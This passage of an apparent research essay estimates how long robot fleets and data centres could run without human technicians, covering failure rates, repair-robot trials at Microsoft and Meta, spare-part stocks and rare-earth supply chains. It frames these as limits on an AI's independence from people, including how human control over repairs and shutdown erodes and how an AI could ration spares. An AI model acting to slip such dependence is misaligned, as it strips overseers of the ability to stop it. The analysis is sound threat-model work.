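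IRON recharges instead, standing or sitting. Twenty minutes of charging gives it an hour and a half of work, so it can work about 82 per cent of the time, and keeping nine workstations constantly occupied would take eleven robots. A robot on this schedule would charge 13 times a day, or about 4,800 times a year. He Xiaopeng gave no figure for how many charges the battery can take. Neither charging nor swapping restores a worn-out battery, so someone has to supply a new one.

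Heat may also limit working time. Figure, the American company whose robots worked at BMW, livestreamed three humanoids taking turns sorting packages. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a robotics hobbyist who watched noted that each robot worked for about an hour and suggested that it then needed to cool down as well as recharge. This is one viewer's guess, but *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) also lists heat management as a difficulty in continuous factory work, along with durability and component life.

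### Finding faults and planning repairs

According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says that a robot in the broadcast reset itself when it got stuck, and that one with a hardware or software fault would leave for maintenance while another took its place. These claims cover noticing a fault and getting the robot to the workshop, where people presumably repair it. IRON checks itself after a fall, which likewise alerts someone that it may need repair.

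Engineers can fix some faults remotely. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, runs its fleet-management software in Amazon's cloud, according to its engineers Corpuz and Bogle (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*. One software fix can reach many sites this way without anyone travelling, but someone still has to visit to fix a worn gear. IRON does most of its computing on board and can navigate offline, so it would probably lose less if its connection failed.

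Owners can avoid many breakdowns by replacing parts on a schedule. Suppose a robot's hand usually lasts 1,000 working hours and its owner replaces it after 800. This wastes a fifth of the hand's life but prevents most unexpected breakdowns. In a shortage, the owner could keep each hand until it failed and get 25 per cent more work from the same stock. A fleet could therefore keep running through an embargo with fewer spares than it normally uses.

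Setting such a schedule requires knowing how long parts last. UBTech, XPeng, Figure and Agility do not seem to have published service lives for their robots' hands or joints.

### How often robots fail

Engineers usually measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is the total working time of a group of machines divided by the number of failures. Manufacturers of industrial robot arms claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours, the higher of which is more than eleven years of non-stop work. But Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, warns that real installations may not be as reliable as their users want.

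One reason is that an arm works with a gripper, a feeder and sensors, and a fault in any of them can stop the work. If the parts fail independently, their failure rates add up:

1/F = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂ + 1/F₃ + …

Here F is the mean time between failures for the whole installation, and F₁, F₂ and so on are the times for its parts. The formula also applies to the parts of a humanoid. IRON has 76 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and each typically needs its own actuator. Even if every actuator averaged 100,000 hours between failures, one of the 76 would fail about every 1,300 hours, or every eight weeks of continuous work. Many of those failures would affect only a finger. But a humanoid's actuators probably fail sooner than a factory arm's, because they have to be light and survive falls.

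None of the four companies seems to have published a mean time between failures for its humanoids. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" in its 1,250 hours at BMW. Two failures would be one every 625 hours, and twenty would be one every 62.5.

Figure's other totals leave a similar gap. Its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, three for each car, which would take about 700 hours at the target of 84 seconds per car. The robots ran for over 1,250 hours. Pauses in BMW's production could explain the whole difference, but so could slow loading or frequent resets.

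Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. This is probably the best record of any humanoid, but it is spread over an undisclosed number of machines. The investment firm Dynamo reports that Agility assumes a working life of five years, and calculates that a Digit has to work 330 hours a month to cost no more than a human worker. At that rate, a Digit would work almost 20,000 hours in five years. The total so far is therefore equal to about three robots' working lives, which is too little to show how Digits wear as they age.

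A robot with a high success rate may still need frequent help or repair. The Chinese company AgiBot reports that its G2 robot handled about 310 tablet computers an hour on a production line and succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time, according to IIoT World. At exactly 99.9 per cent, it would still fail at a task about every three hours, and somebody might have to clear up after it. Even if nothing on the robot broke during the 140-hour test, its mean time between breakdowns could be as short as 47 hours, since a robot that unreliable would still get through such a test without a breakdown about one time in twenty.

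These numbers determine how many technicians a fleet needs, which the four companies also do not seem to publish. Suppose 100 robots each work 100 hours a week and fail at random, and a technician who works 40 hours a week needs four hours for each repair.

| Mean time between failures | Repairs a week | Technicians needed | Robots broken after one week without repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100 | 10 | 63 |
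| 300 hours | 33 | 3 to 4 | 28 |
| 1,000 hours | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Withdrawing the technicians would severely impair the first fleet within days but have little effect on the last fleet during the first week. Better reliability therefore makes this a weaker means of control, even if the robots never learn to repair anything.

### What companies choose to publish

Agility says it has more than 300 million dollars in orders. GeekWire reports that this figure comes from a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots with an unnamed customer, and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. Dynamo adds that the customer holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares in Agility, in proportion to its orders. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the company's net sales as 1.8 million dollars, citing a filing with the American securities regulator. Such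 filings are better evidence than press releases, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Agility's fee of 8,500 dollars a month covers both software and maintenance, so the cost of repairs alone is unclear.

Customers' decisions are also some evidence of whether the robots are useful. Fortune (2025) questioned how Figure had described its work at BMW. But according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, BMW has since decided to use Figure's next model for a logistics task, so it presumably found the first trial worthwhile.

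A company can mislead by choosing which results to announce, even if every announcement is true. If it runs ten pilot projects, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of lasting a month without a breakdown, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. The company could truthfully advertise a month without a breakdown for a robot that usually fails sooner. To measure reliability, outsiders would need the hours and stoppages of every robot, including those sent back to the factory.

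Videos are even weaker evidence. In November 2025 UBTech released footage of hundreds of Walker S2 robots marching into shipping containers. According to Shenzhen Government Online, Adcock, whose company Figure competes with UBTech, claimed that most of them were fake. TechRadar reports that Figure's own broadcast later met with similar suspicion. The broadcast showed hours of uninterrupted package sorting, but a spare robot was always ready to step in, so it is little evidence of how long any one robot can last. The task was also less demanding than warehouse work, because the same packages went round a loop.

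The number of robots in use is also a poor guide to how robots wear out. VnExpress, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that customers installed about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but mainly for data collection and research. Far fewer were doing the kind of work that would show wear.

### What humanoids still fail at

For *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job*, the Reuters journalists Chen, Baptista and Park (2026) visited a training centre in Liuzhou where people wearing headsets steer more than 100 humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packing noodles. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice gets one in 300. Because people control these movements, the hardware and the controls must be at fault as well as any poor judgement by the robots' software.

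The executives and researchers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed were more concerned about software, and said that humanoids struggle whenever a job departs from the routine. Chen and colleagues quote Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, complaining that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working". Notebookcheck's summary of their investigation adds that a change in lighting or in the angle of an object can make a robot fail, and that some robots work at about 20 per cent of a person's speed. UBTech itself estimated in January that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a person. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reported in its comment *UBTech* that the company's partnerships with large technology firms had not gone beyond pilots and concept tests.

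Humanoids do better at narrow jobs. The Chinese company Aitu told People's Daily that its robots succeed 97 per cent of the time at separating pieces of fabric, when working on one type of product with one type of cloth. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots still cannot run a whole production process without people.

Slowness matters less for repair than for production. If a technician needs four hours for a job, a robot working at a fifth of the speed needs 20, which is only 2 per cent of the fleet's labour if each robot fails once every 1,000 working hours. Trouble with unfamiliar situations, which the ALOHA arms also had, matters much more because breakdowns vary so much. That weakness may not last, as robot software is improving quickly and the journalists visited Liuzhou in April 2026.

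### Repair in orbit

Robots in space already repair equipment that people cannot easily reach, but people usually guide them. Robots do this work because sending astronauts would be too expensive or dangerous, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2014, Dextre repaired another robot it depended on, the arm that carries it to its other jobs, by swapping a camera.

Spacecraft have also serviced each other with less guidance. In 2007, in the American experiment Orbital Express, one spacecraft used a robotic arm to install a battery in another. Engineers had built both spacecraft with fittings that the arm could handle. Standard fittings make robotic repair much easier, which is why data centres are a promising place for it. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with a communications satellite that was running low on fuel and took over its steering, so the satellite could return to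 service without being refuelled or repaired.

A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so an operator on Earth could not guide a robot's screwdriver there. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the researchers behind the six-legged Paris robot, has suggested sending a "mother robot" that could supply damaged robots with new modules and reassemble them. It would have to bring the modules from Earth or make them itself.

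## Robots that repair the data centres AI runs on

A large AI system can lose a robot it controls and keep running, but if its data centre loses its servers, network, cooling or power, the AI stops running there and every robot it controls from there stops receiving commands. A data centre is also an easier place for a robot mechanic to work than most, because the floors are level, the equipment sits in rows of racks, and much of it slides or plugs into place.

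People still do most of the repairs. When a cloud service's software detects a hardware fault, it creates a ticket listing what needs repair and where, and a technician goes to fix it. According to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, this usually takes days, or hours if the fault is urgent. They worked at Microsoft and wanted robots to do the repairs in minutes.

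### Fixing a network link

The Microsoft team began with the network because it has a huge number of links, which often fail. Many links use fibre cables connected to optical transceivers, small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Some links fail completely, while others "flap", working normally for a while and then losing data. Dirt on the end of a fibre is a common cause of flapping.

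Technicians usually try the easiest remedy first and go on to the next if the link fails again:

1. They reseat the transceiver, which means unplugging it, waiting a few seconds and plugging it back in. This restarts the device and may improve its electrical contact.
2. They separate the transceiver from its cable, then inspect and clean both.
3. They replace the transceiver and eventually the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks.
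4. They replace the network card or switch that the transceiver plugs into.

This routine makes the job much easier to automate, because the software has already identified the failed link and nobody has to diagnose the cause before trying a fix. By contrast, repairing the factory arm in the first section began with a technician studying graphs.

Hong and colleagues built two prototype robots for the first two steps. One has a slim gripper that slides between cables, moves them gently apart and pulls out a transceiver without pressing on the fibre. The other detaches the cable, photographs the ends, cleans whatever fails inspection and puts everything back together. Fast links may use cables with eight fibre cores, and the robot can inspect all eight in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole operation takes a few minutes. If the robot can't confirm that the parts are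 clean, it calls for human help.

Robots might also cause fewer new faults. A technician reaching for one transceiver often moves other cables, which can interrupt their links. A robot could report in advance which cables it will touch, so that the software can reroute their traffic.

### Five levels of automation

Hong and colleagues adapted a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What machines do | What people do |
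|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No repair work | Everything |
| 1: operator assistance | Help with parts of a job | Operate the machines |
| 2: partial | Specialised tasks, alone or by teleoperation | Supervise or steer |
| 3: high | Whole tasks from start to finish | Supervise a little |
| 4: full | Every repair in the data centre | Oversee the site if they wish, without entering the halls |

The team placed its robots between levels 2 and 3, but said even the basic machinery for levels 1 and 2 was hard to build. The cleaning robot works at level 1 if a technician brings it each transceiver, and at level 2 or 3 if the gripper robot does. The team said that running an entire data centre as a self-maintaining system was "many years away".

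Hong and colleagues also expected levels 3 and 4 to be easier to reach once level 2 was working. This may be too optimistic about level 4, which includes rare repairs that robots would have had little chance to practise.

A fully self-maintaining system would not need tickets for technicians, because its software would schedule and monitor the repairs itself. That would save time but also remove a point at which a person can decide not to make a repair.

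### Results since 2024

In Microsoft's next paper, *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding and Planning* (May 2025), Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues tested the gripper among real cables. A robot had to reseat a transceiver in a randomly chosen port, and the team rearranged the cables before each trial. The robot used two cameras to build a three-dimensional model of the cables, then planned a path that pushed them out of the way.

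The robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3 per cent), but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 per cent. Most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables bunch together. The planning software succeeded in 92.6 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes, but there it received the exact position of every cable. Both tests used a single row of cables with some free space between them, and many real racks are more crowded. The trials measured only whether the robot could handle a transceiver, so they don't show how often reseating one fixes a fault.

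Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* lists only the 2024 and 2025 papers under its robotics work, and Microsoft does not seem to have published repair results from a working data centre. However, it has found a way to avoid some repairs. Converge Digest (2026) reported in July that Microsoft would install a new type of fibre connector from 3M. In an ordinary connector, the ends of the fibres touch, so dirt between them can block the light. The new connector widens the beam, which makes it less sensitive to dirt. The companies say this reduces routine cleaning and inspection, which would make a data centre less dependent on technicians even without robots.

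Engineers at the chip company Analog Devices have tested a robot arm on the cleaning step, in which it unplugs a fibre connector, wipes it on a pad and plugs it back in. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 76 per cent, but this figure averages two stages, grasping the connector and inserting it. The robot made 48 attempts, and the team added the successful grasps to the successful insertions and divided by 96, so 76 per cent means 73 successes in total. Judging by the range the team gives for its better set-ups, between 42 and 47 of these were grasps, which leaves 26 to 31 insertions. The robot therefore completed the whole job in only about 54 to 65 per cent of attempts, on a test board with no other cables plugged in.

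It also failed when someone removed a red block from the background and when the cable along its arm hung differently. The team solved the first problem by cropping the camera images and the second with a pulley that kept the cable in place. However, each stage needed only about 100 human demonstrations, while the ALOHA arms needed more than 5,000 to learn to replace a finger. If a few hundred demonstrations are enough for each new repair, operators could teach robots many repairs fairly cheaply.

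### Meta's trials

Meta is testing robots in its data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers.

| Robot | Job | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | On trial in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switching servers off and on | On trial |
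| ABB machines | Reseating components | On trial in New Albany, Ohio |
| Rack movers and inventory robots | Moving heavy racks and tracking stock | In use at several sites |

Meta's rack movers went from trial to regular use within about three years. In 2023, TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* described them as motorised carts that carry up to 1,500 kilograms. But moving a rack takes much less dexterity than plugging in a cable, so the newer robots could easily take longer to reach regular use.

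The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, which puts them at about level 2 on Microsoft's scale. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Companies buy these systems to run AI, so the robots are least ready for some of the equipment that matters most for AI. Even the inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. According to tbreak, people also have to open doors for some of the robots and guide them between buildings.

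*Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) reports that staff fear losing their jobs. One worker told WIRED they had thought physical jobs were safe for a while, "but not anymore". The worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles.

Meta declined to comment on the trials. Eric Xu, a senior robotics manager there, has said publicly that the company's long-term goals for robots include responding to incidents and doing preventive maintenance. But Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programmes to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work.

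Helen Oleynikova, who runs the Swiss start-up Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." Her robotics work at Google, Microsoft and Nvidia makes her well placed to judge, but she also has a product to sell. Oladimeji (2026) reports that Exclaim has raised $4.95 million to build mobile robots that clean optical parts, reconnect cables and replace drives.

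Outside these trials, data-centre robots mostly monitor sites rather than repair equipment. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that four-legged robots now guard several of the largest American sites. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists security patrols, leak detection, temperature checks, and pressing buttons and opening doors by remote control among the most practical jobs for robots now. It describes cabling and swapping server components as much harder, especially in older halls with mixed equipment.

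### What people still do

The trials at Microsoft and Meta concern computing and network equipment, and even there robots can do only part of the work. They leave at least these jobs to people:

- repairing power equipment, such as transformers, switchgear and backup generators
- repairing cooling plant, including pumps, chillers and pipes
- laying new fibre and cabling the densest racks
- diagnosing unusual faults, for which the usual sequence of remedies does not work
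- repairing the repair robots

Robots can help with some data centre maintenance. A patrol robot might spot an overheating cable or a leaking pipe, but a person then has to mend it. Meta's training programmes suggest that it expects to need electricians and plumbers for years.

Hong and colleagues knew that the robots would need repairs too, and did not want today's data-centre technicians to become "the technicians of robots in the future". They proposed many small robots with shared parts, which would be cheaper and easier to maintain than one large machine. This would reduce the technicians' repair work but not eliminate it, unless the robots could also service one another.

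Partial automation of repairs could keep more of a data centre's processors running. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI processors, each with one network link that fails on average once every five years. Five or six links would then fail every day. If each repair takes two days, about 11 processors are out of action at any time. If robots can do it in ten minutes, usually none are.

If all the technicians left and no robots replaced them, about 1.6 per cent of the links would have failed after a month and 18 per cent after a year. If robots could fix nine in ten failures, the loss after a year would be about 2 per cent. These figures assume that each failed link idles one processor. Hong and colleagues warn that a single failed link can take a significant fraction of an AI cluster offline, so the loss could be much larger. Giving every processor a spare link would cost too much and use too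 much power.

Power and cooling failures are rarer, but one of them can stop a whole hall. If the same data centre had, on average, one such failure every two years that only people could repair, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of going a year without one. Robots that fixed every network fault would not improve those odds. How long a data centre could run unattended therefore depends heavily on its power and cooling plant, even though technicians may spend far more time on cables.

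### Halls designed for robots

Operators can make robotic repair easier by changing the building and its equipment. Large data centres use tens of different transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch follows a standard, but the end that people grip varies in shape, colour, material and stiffness. Hong and colleagues recommend reducing this variety so that robots can handle the parts more easily.

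They also doubt that humanoids are the right shape for most of the work. Racks can hold 52 standard units and stand about 2.3 metres high, and technicians often can't get a finger between the cables. Small robots that travel along a rack or row could work in spaces too tight for a person or a humanoid.

Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a prototype library designed around robots. The library is for Project Silica, which stores data on pieces of glass, and autonomous robots carry the glass between the machines that write, store and read it. Moving the glass is far simpler than repairing servers, partly because the designers could choose what the robots would have to pick up.

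Data Center Frontier expects whole buildings to be designed for robots eventually. It suggests standard rack layouts, markers that help robots find their position, robot-safe aisles, and power and cooling equipment with maintenance points that robots can reach. Reachable power and cooling equipment would matter most for a data centre without people. But Data Center Frontier puts such buildings in the final phase of its roadmap. It expects robots to begin basic handling work in live halls before then, between about 2028 and 2030. Exclaim is trying to avoid the wait by building robots that need no changes to the hall.

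Hong and colleagues say that at level 4, designers could arrange halls for high density and energy efficiency instead of human access. Robots might also install network layouts that are more efficient but too complicated for people to wire by hand. Such a hall would be cheaper to run, but technicians could not easily take over if the robots failed. It would also need fewer people on site, so fewer could notice a problem or switch the equipment off by hand.

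## Parts and materials that robots cannot yet make

The robots in Microsoft's and Meta's data-centre trials clean, reseat or swap parts that people have made. Robots that repaired other robots would also depend on parts made by people, so even a fleet that did all its own repairs would gradually stop working once it ran out of spares. How long that would take depends on which parts wear out, how many the fleet has in stock, and whether it could find or make substitutes.

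The parts of a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's analysis *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost, sensors for 10 to 20, computers for 10 to 15, and batteries and the structure for 5 to 10 each. Robots with 3D printers and machine tools could most easily make the structure themselves, but a fleet that made all its own frames and casings would still have to get at least 90 per cent of its parts, by cost, from outside.

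### Inside a joint

In an electric motor, copper coils push and pull on permanent magnets. The motor turns fast but weakly, while a robot's knee or elbow has to move slowly and with great force. Most actuators therefore also contain a reducer, a set of gears that reduces speed and increases force.

Many humanoid joints use a strain-wave reducer, in which a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside sits in a rigid ring with slightly more teeth on the inside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

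The cup must be thin enough to bend and strong enough not to crack. If the motor averages 1,000 turns a minute, each part of the cup's rim bends 1.2 billion times in 10,000 hours. Manufacturers need very uniform steel, accurate gear-cutting machines and instruments that can check the teeth. McKinsey expects demand to outgrow supply because new production lines need special tooling and long testing before customers accept the parts.

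Some robot limbs use a planetary roller screw, which turns the motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers travel around a threaded shaft and spread the load over many small contacts. If the threads do not match closely, a few threads carry most of the load and wear out early.

Bearings let all these parts turn with little friction. Manufacturers grind the steel balls and rings to within thousandths of a millimetre, which most small workshops can't do. But bearings are easier to get than reducers or roller screws, because almost every other machine needs them too.

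### Batteries and sensors

To make a lithium-ion battery, a factory coats metal foils with thin layers of powder, dries them, and stacks or winds them into cells. It adds the liquid electrolyte in a very dry room and then charges each cell slowly for the first time. A speck of metal or a little moisture can ruin a cell.

A force sensor in a robot's wrist or ankle has a metal body that bends slightly under load, and small gauges that turn the bending into an electrical signal. The manufacturer has to calibrate each sensor by applying known forces and twists in every direction. McKinsey reports that factories have automated little of this work. It also reports that the car and phone industries, which have made batteries and cameras cheap, do little to lower the price of these sensors because they hardly use them.

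Official statistics do not seem to include the labour used to make each of these parts, so the last column below is a rough judgement based on how manufacturers produce them.

| Part | Main producers | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China | Tune presses and furnaces, partly from experience |
| Strain-wave reducers | A few firms, including Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and Leaderdrive | Set up machines, inspect parts, test new designs |
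| Roller screws | A few specialists, including SKF | Set up grinding machines, inspect parts |
| Bearings | Large firms in many countries | Maintain mostly automatic lines |
| Battery cells | Large firms such as CATL, LG, Panasonic and Samsung | Maintain mostly automatic lines, trace defects |
| Force sensors | A few firms, including ATI and OnRobot | Much of the assembly and calibration |
| Advanced chips | Mainly Taiwan, with equipment from several countries | Maintain and adjust the equipment |

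China's position is stronger than a count of companies would suggest. Cheng Xin of the consulting firm Bain, quoted in Tom's Hardware, estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of the expertise in manufacturing robots and their core components is in China.

### From ore to magnet

The strongest common magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful but hard to separate because they are chemically very similar. According to Argus Media's *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025), the industry estimates that a humanoid robot needs 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets.

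*Rare Earth Elements*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, describes how rare earths get from mine to magnet. A typical mine crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. A chemical plant then dissolves the rare earths and separates them by solvent extraction, in which one element moves slightly more readily than another from a watery solution into an oily one.

Each extraction stage separates the elements only slightly. If a stage multiplies the ratio of one element to another by 1.5, then starting from equal amounts, it takes 18 stages to reach a ratio above 1,000 to 1 (1.5¹⁷ is about 985 and 1.5¹⁸ is about 1,478). Real plants have to separate many elements and recover most of each, so they use dozens to hundreds of stages.

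The plant turns the purified oxide into metal, often by passing a current through molten salt. Another factory melts the metal with iron and boron, cools the alloy into flakes and mills them to powder. A press squeezes the powder in a magnetic field so the grains point the same way, and a furnace fuses them into a solid block. Workers or machines then cut, coat and magnetise the block. Magnets that must stay strong when hot also contain small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer rare earths.

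China's share rises along this chain. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and produced 94 per cent of sintered magnets, the high-performance kind made in a furnace, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026) puts China's share of refining in 2025 at 84 per cent, so other countries are making some progress.

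Opening mines elsewhere does not solve the problem, because the equipment also comes mostly from China. The IEA estimates that for the later stages, equipment from elsewhere can cost 5 to 12 times as much and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. Only one company outside China supplies machines for the most economical method of coating magnets with dysprosium or terbium. Factories also lack experience running the furnaces and data on how different ores behave during extraction. To make magnets from ore, robots would need these machines and this knowledge, and would have to maintain the machines.

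### From quartz to chip

Chipmaking starts with quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, leaving silicon about 99 per cent pure. Chips need silicon with impurities below about one atom in a billion, so a chemical plant turns the silicon into a liquid compound, distils it, and deposits pure silicon from its vapour onto hot rods.

Another company melts the silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz, much of which comes from around one small town in North Carolina. The company dips a seed crystal into the melt, slowly pulls out a single crystal 30 centimetres wide, saws it into wafers and polishes them.

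A chip plant builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer it adds a light-sensitive coating, projects a pattern onto it, washes away part of the coating, and etches the exposed surface or adds material to it. This patterning with light is called lithography. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, which a lithography machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it depends on thousands of suppliers.

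Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and several months. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37 per cent of the chips would work, compared with 90 per cent if each step spoiled one in ten thousand. Chip plants already move wafers between machines automatically, but engineers still have to find out why a step has begun to fail, and much of what they know is not written down.

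Older, much simpler chips can control a robot's motors, and McKinsey reports that most humanoid makers buy ready-made computer modules for the robot's other computing, usually from Nvidia. The supply of some other chip materials is as concentrated as that of magnets. The IEA finds that only one or two specialised suppliers provide the equipment for refining gallium to the purity that some chips need. China banned gallium exports to the United States but has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

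### China's export controls

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere temporarily cut production or closed lines. China then granted licences and exports recovered. Its magnet exports for 2025 came to 57,392 tonnes, 1.3 per cent less than in 2024, according to S&P Global.

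Tesla seems to be the only robot maker to have publicly reported lost production. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on 22 April 2025 that the "magnet issue" had affected its Optimus humanoid. Fortune adds that Optimus needs these magnets because the motors in its arms must fit into a small space without overheating. Musk did not say how many robots Tesla had failed to build. His remark is good evidence that a shortage can reach a robot maker within three weeks, but it doesn't show how much damage a long one would do.

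China announced much wider controls in October 2025. They added five rare earths and would also have covered goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths or technology. China suspended these controls a month later, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licences are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

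The United States banned imports of Chinese robots in July 2026, and China threatened to retaliate, with rare earths as one source of leverage, according to Stan's *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (2026). From 29 December, China will require export licences for some legged robots, such as heavy robot dogs, and for powerful joints made for them. The hardware rule leaves out most two-legged robots, but the rules on software and know-how cover every legged robot as well as robot hands, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026). A foreign company might therefore be able to buy a Chinese humanoid without a licence but need one to learn how to build it.

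The United States imports all the refined dysprosium and terbium it uses, and its government has no stockpile of either. That dependence, rather than price, makes the magnets hard to get. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, gives an average 2025 price of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide. If 8 per cent of a humanoid's 4 kilograms of magnets were dysprosium, the oxide needed for them would cost less than $100.

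Export controls can hold back an industry that wants to build millions of robots, but they are hard to enforce against a single fleet because it needs so little material. A thousand humanoids need at most 4 tonnes of magnets, which would fit on one lorry and is about 0.007 per cent of what China exported in 2025. An order of spares for that many robots would easily go unnoticed.

### How long a stock of spares lasts

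Imagine a fleet of 1,000 robots with 30 actuators each. Suppose an actuator lasts 10,000 working hours on average and each robot works 5,000 hours a year. The number of actuators that fail each year is

1,000 × 30 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 15,000

A stock of 30,000 spares would therefore last two years. Published figures can replace some of these assumptions, one at a time.

| What changes | Failures a year | How long 30,000 spares last |
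|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15,000 | 2 years |
| 78 actuators per robot, as in Optimus | 39,000 | 9 months |
| 3,960 working hours a year, which Agility's Digit needs to match the cost of a worker | 11,880 | 2½ years |
| An average life of 40,000 hours | 3,750 | 8 years |

According to McKinsey, 50 of Optimus's 78 actuators are in its hands, so robots with dexterous hands use up spares quickly. The average life affects the result most and is also the least certain figure. The table uses 40,000 hours, the low end of manufacturers' claims for a whole factory arm, but this is probably optimistic for the joints of a walking robot.

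With 30 actuators lasting 10,000 hours on average, Figure's robots would have had about four actuator failures in 1,250 hours of their trial at BMW. Figure's account of the trial is too vague to confirm or rule this out, so it is only a weak check on the assumed lifetime.

Uneven wear would shorten these times. If there are 1,000 spares for each of the 30 positions in the body, but knees last only 5,000 hours, the fleet runs out of knees after one year.

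### What cannibalisation adds

Once the spares are gone, the fleet can still take working actuators from broken robots. If actuators fail at random and are interchangeable, half as many fail each year as are in use at any time, and the number of complete robots after *t* years is

1,000 × e^(−t/2)

Without cannibalisation, a robot stops for good when any of its 30 actuators fails. The fleet then shrinks 30 times as fast as it would with cannibalisation, leaving 1,000 × e^(−15t) robots at time t.

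| Time since the last spare | Working robots with cannibalisation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 959 | 287 |
| 6 months | 779 | 1 or none |
| 1 year | 607 | None |
| 2 years | 368 | None |
| 5 years | 82 | None |

With cannibalisation, the fleet would therefore take 17 months to halve instead of 17 days. The difference would be smaller in a real fleet. Cannibalisation would save fewer robots, because a wrist motor cannot replace a hip motor, and fewer robots would need saving, because one with a broken finger can still carry boxes.

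The AI could also shrink the fleet before parts ran out. The 30,000 installed actuators and 30,000 spares contain enough life for 4,000 robot-years of work. That is enough for 1,000 robots to work for four years, or for 100 to work for 40 with the other 900 stored for parts. Seals, grease and batteries would deteriorate long before 40 years had passed, but an AI that needed only a few robots could still make the stock last far longer than one that needed the whole fleet.

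### Which shortage takes effect first

Robots would run out of electricity before any other supply. XPeng's IRON robot works for about an hour and a half on a charge, so a fleet without its own generators or solar panels would stop within hours of losing outside power. A data centre usually has backup generators with enough fuel for a day or more, so the AI could keep running after its robots had stopped.

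Batteries might wear out sooner than joints. A battery pack that can take 3,000 charges, each giving an hour and a half of work, lasts 4,500 hours, or about eleven months if the robot works 5,000 hours a year. A worn pack still holds some charge, so the robots would work shorter shifts before they stopped altogether.

| What runs out | Assumption | When robots begin to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No supply of their own | Within hours |
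| Batteries | 3,000 charges per pack, no spares | After about a year, gradually |
| Actuators | 30,000 spares for 1,000 robots | After about two years, then gradually |
| Computers | 5 per cent fail each year, no spares | Over many years |
| Magnets and other materials | Robots already built | Only when finished spares run out |

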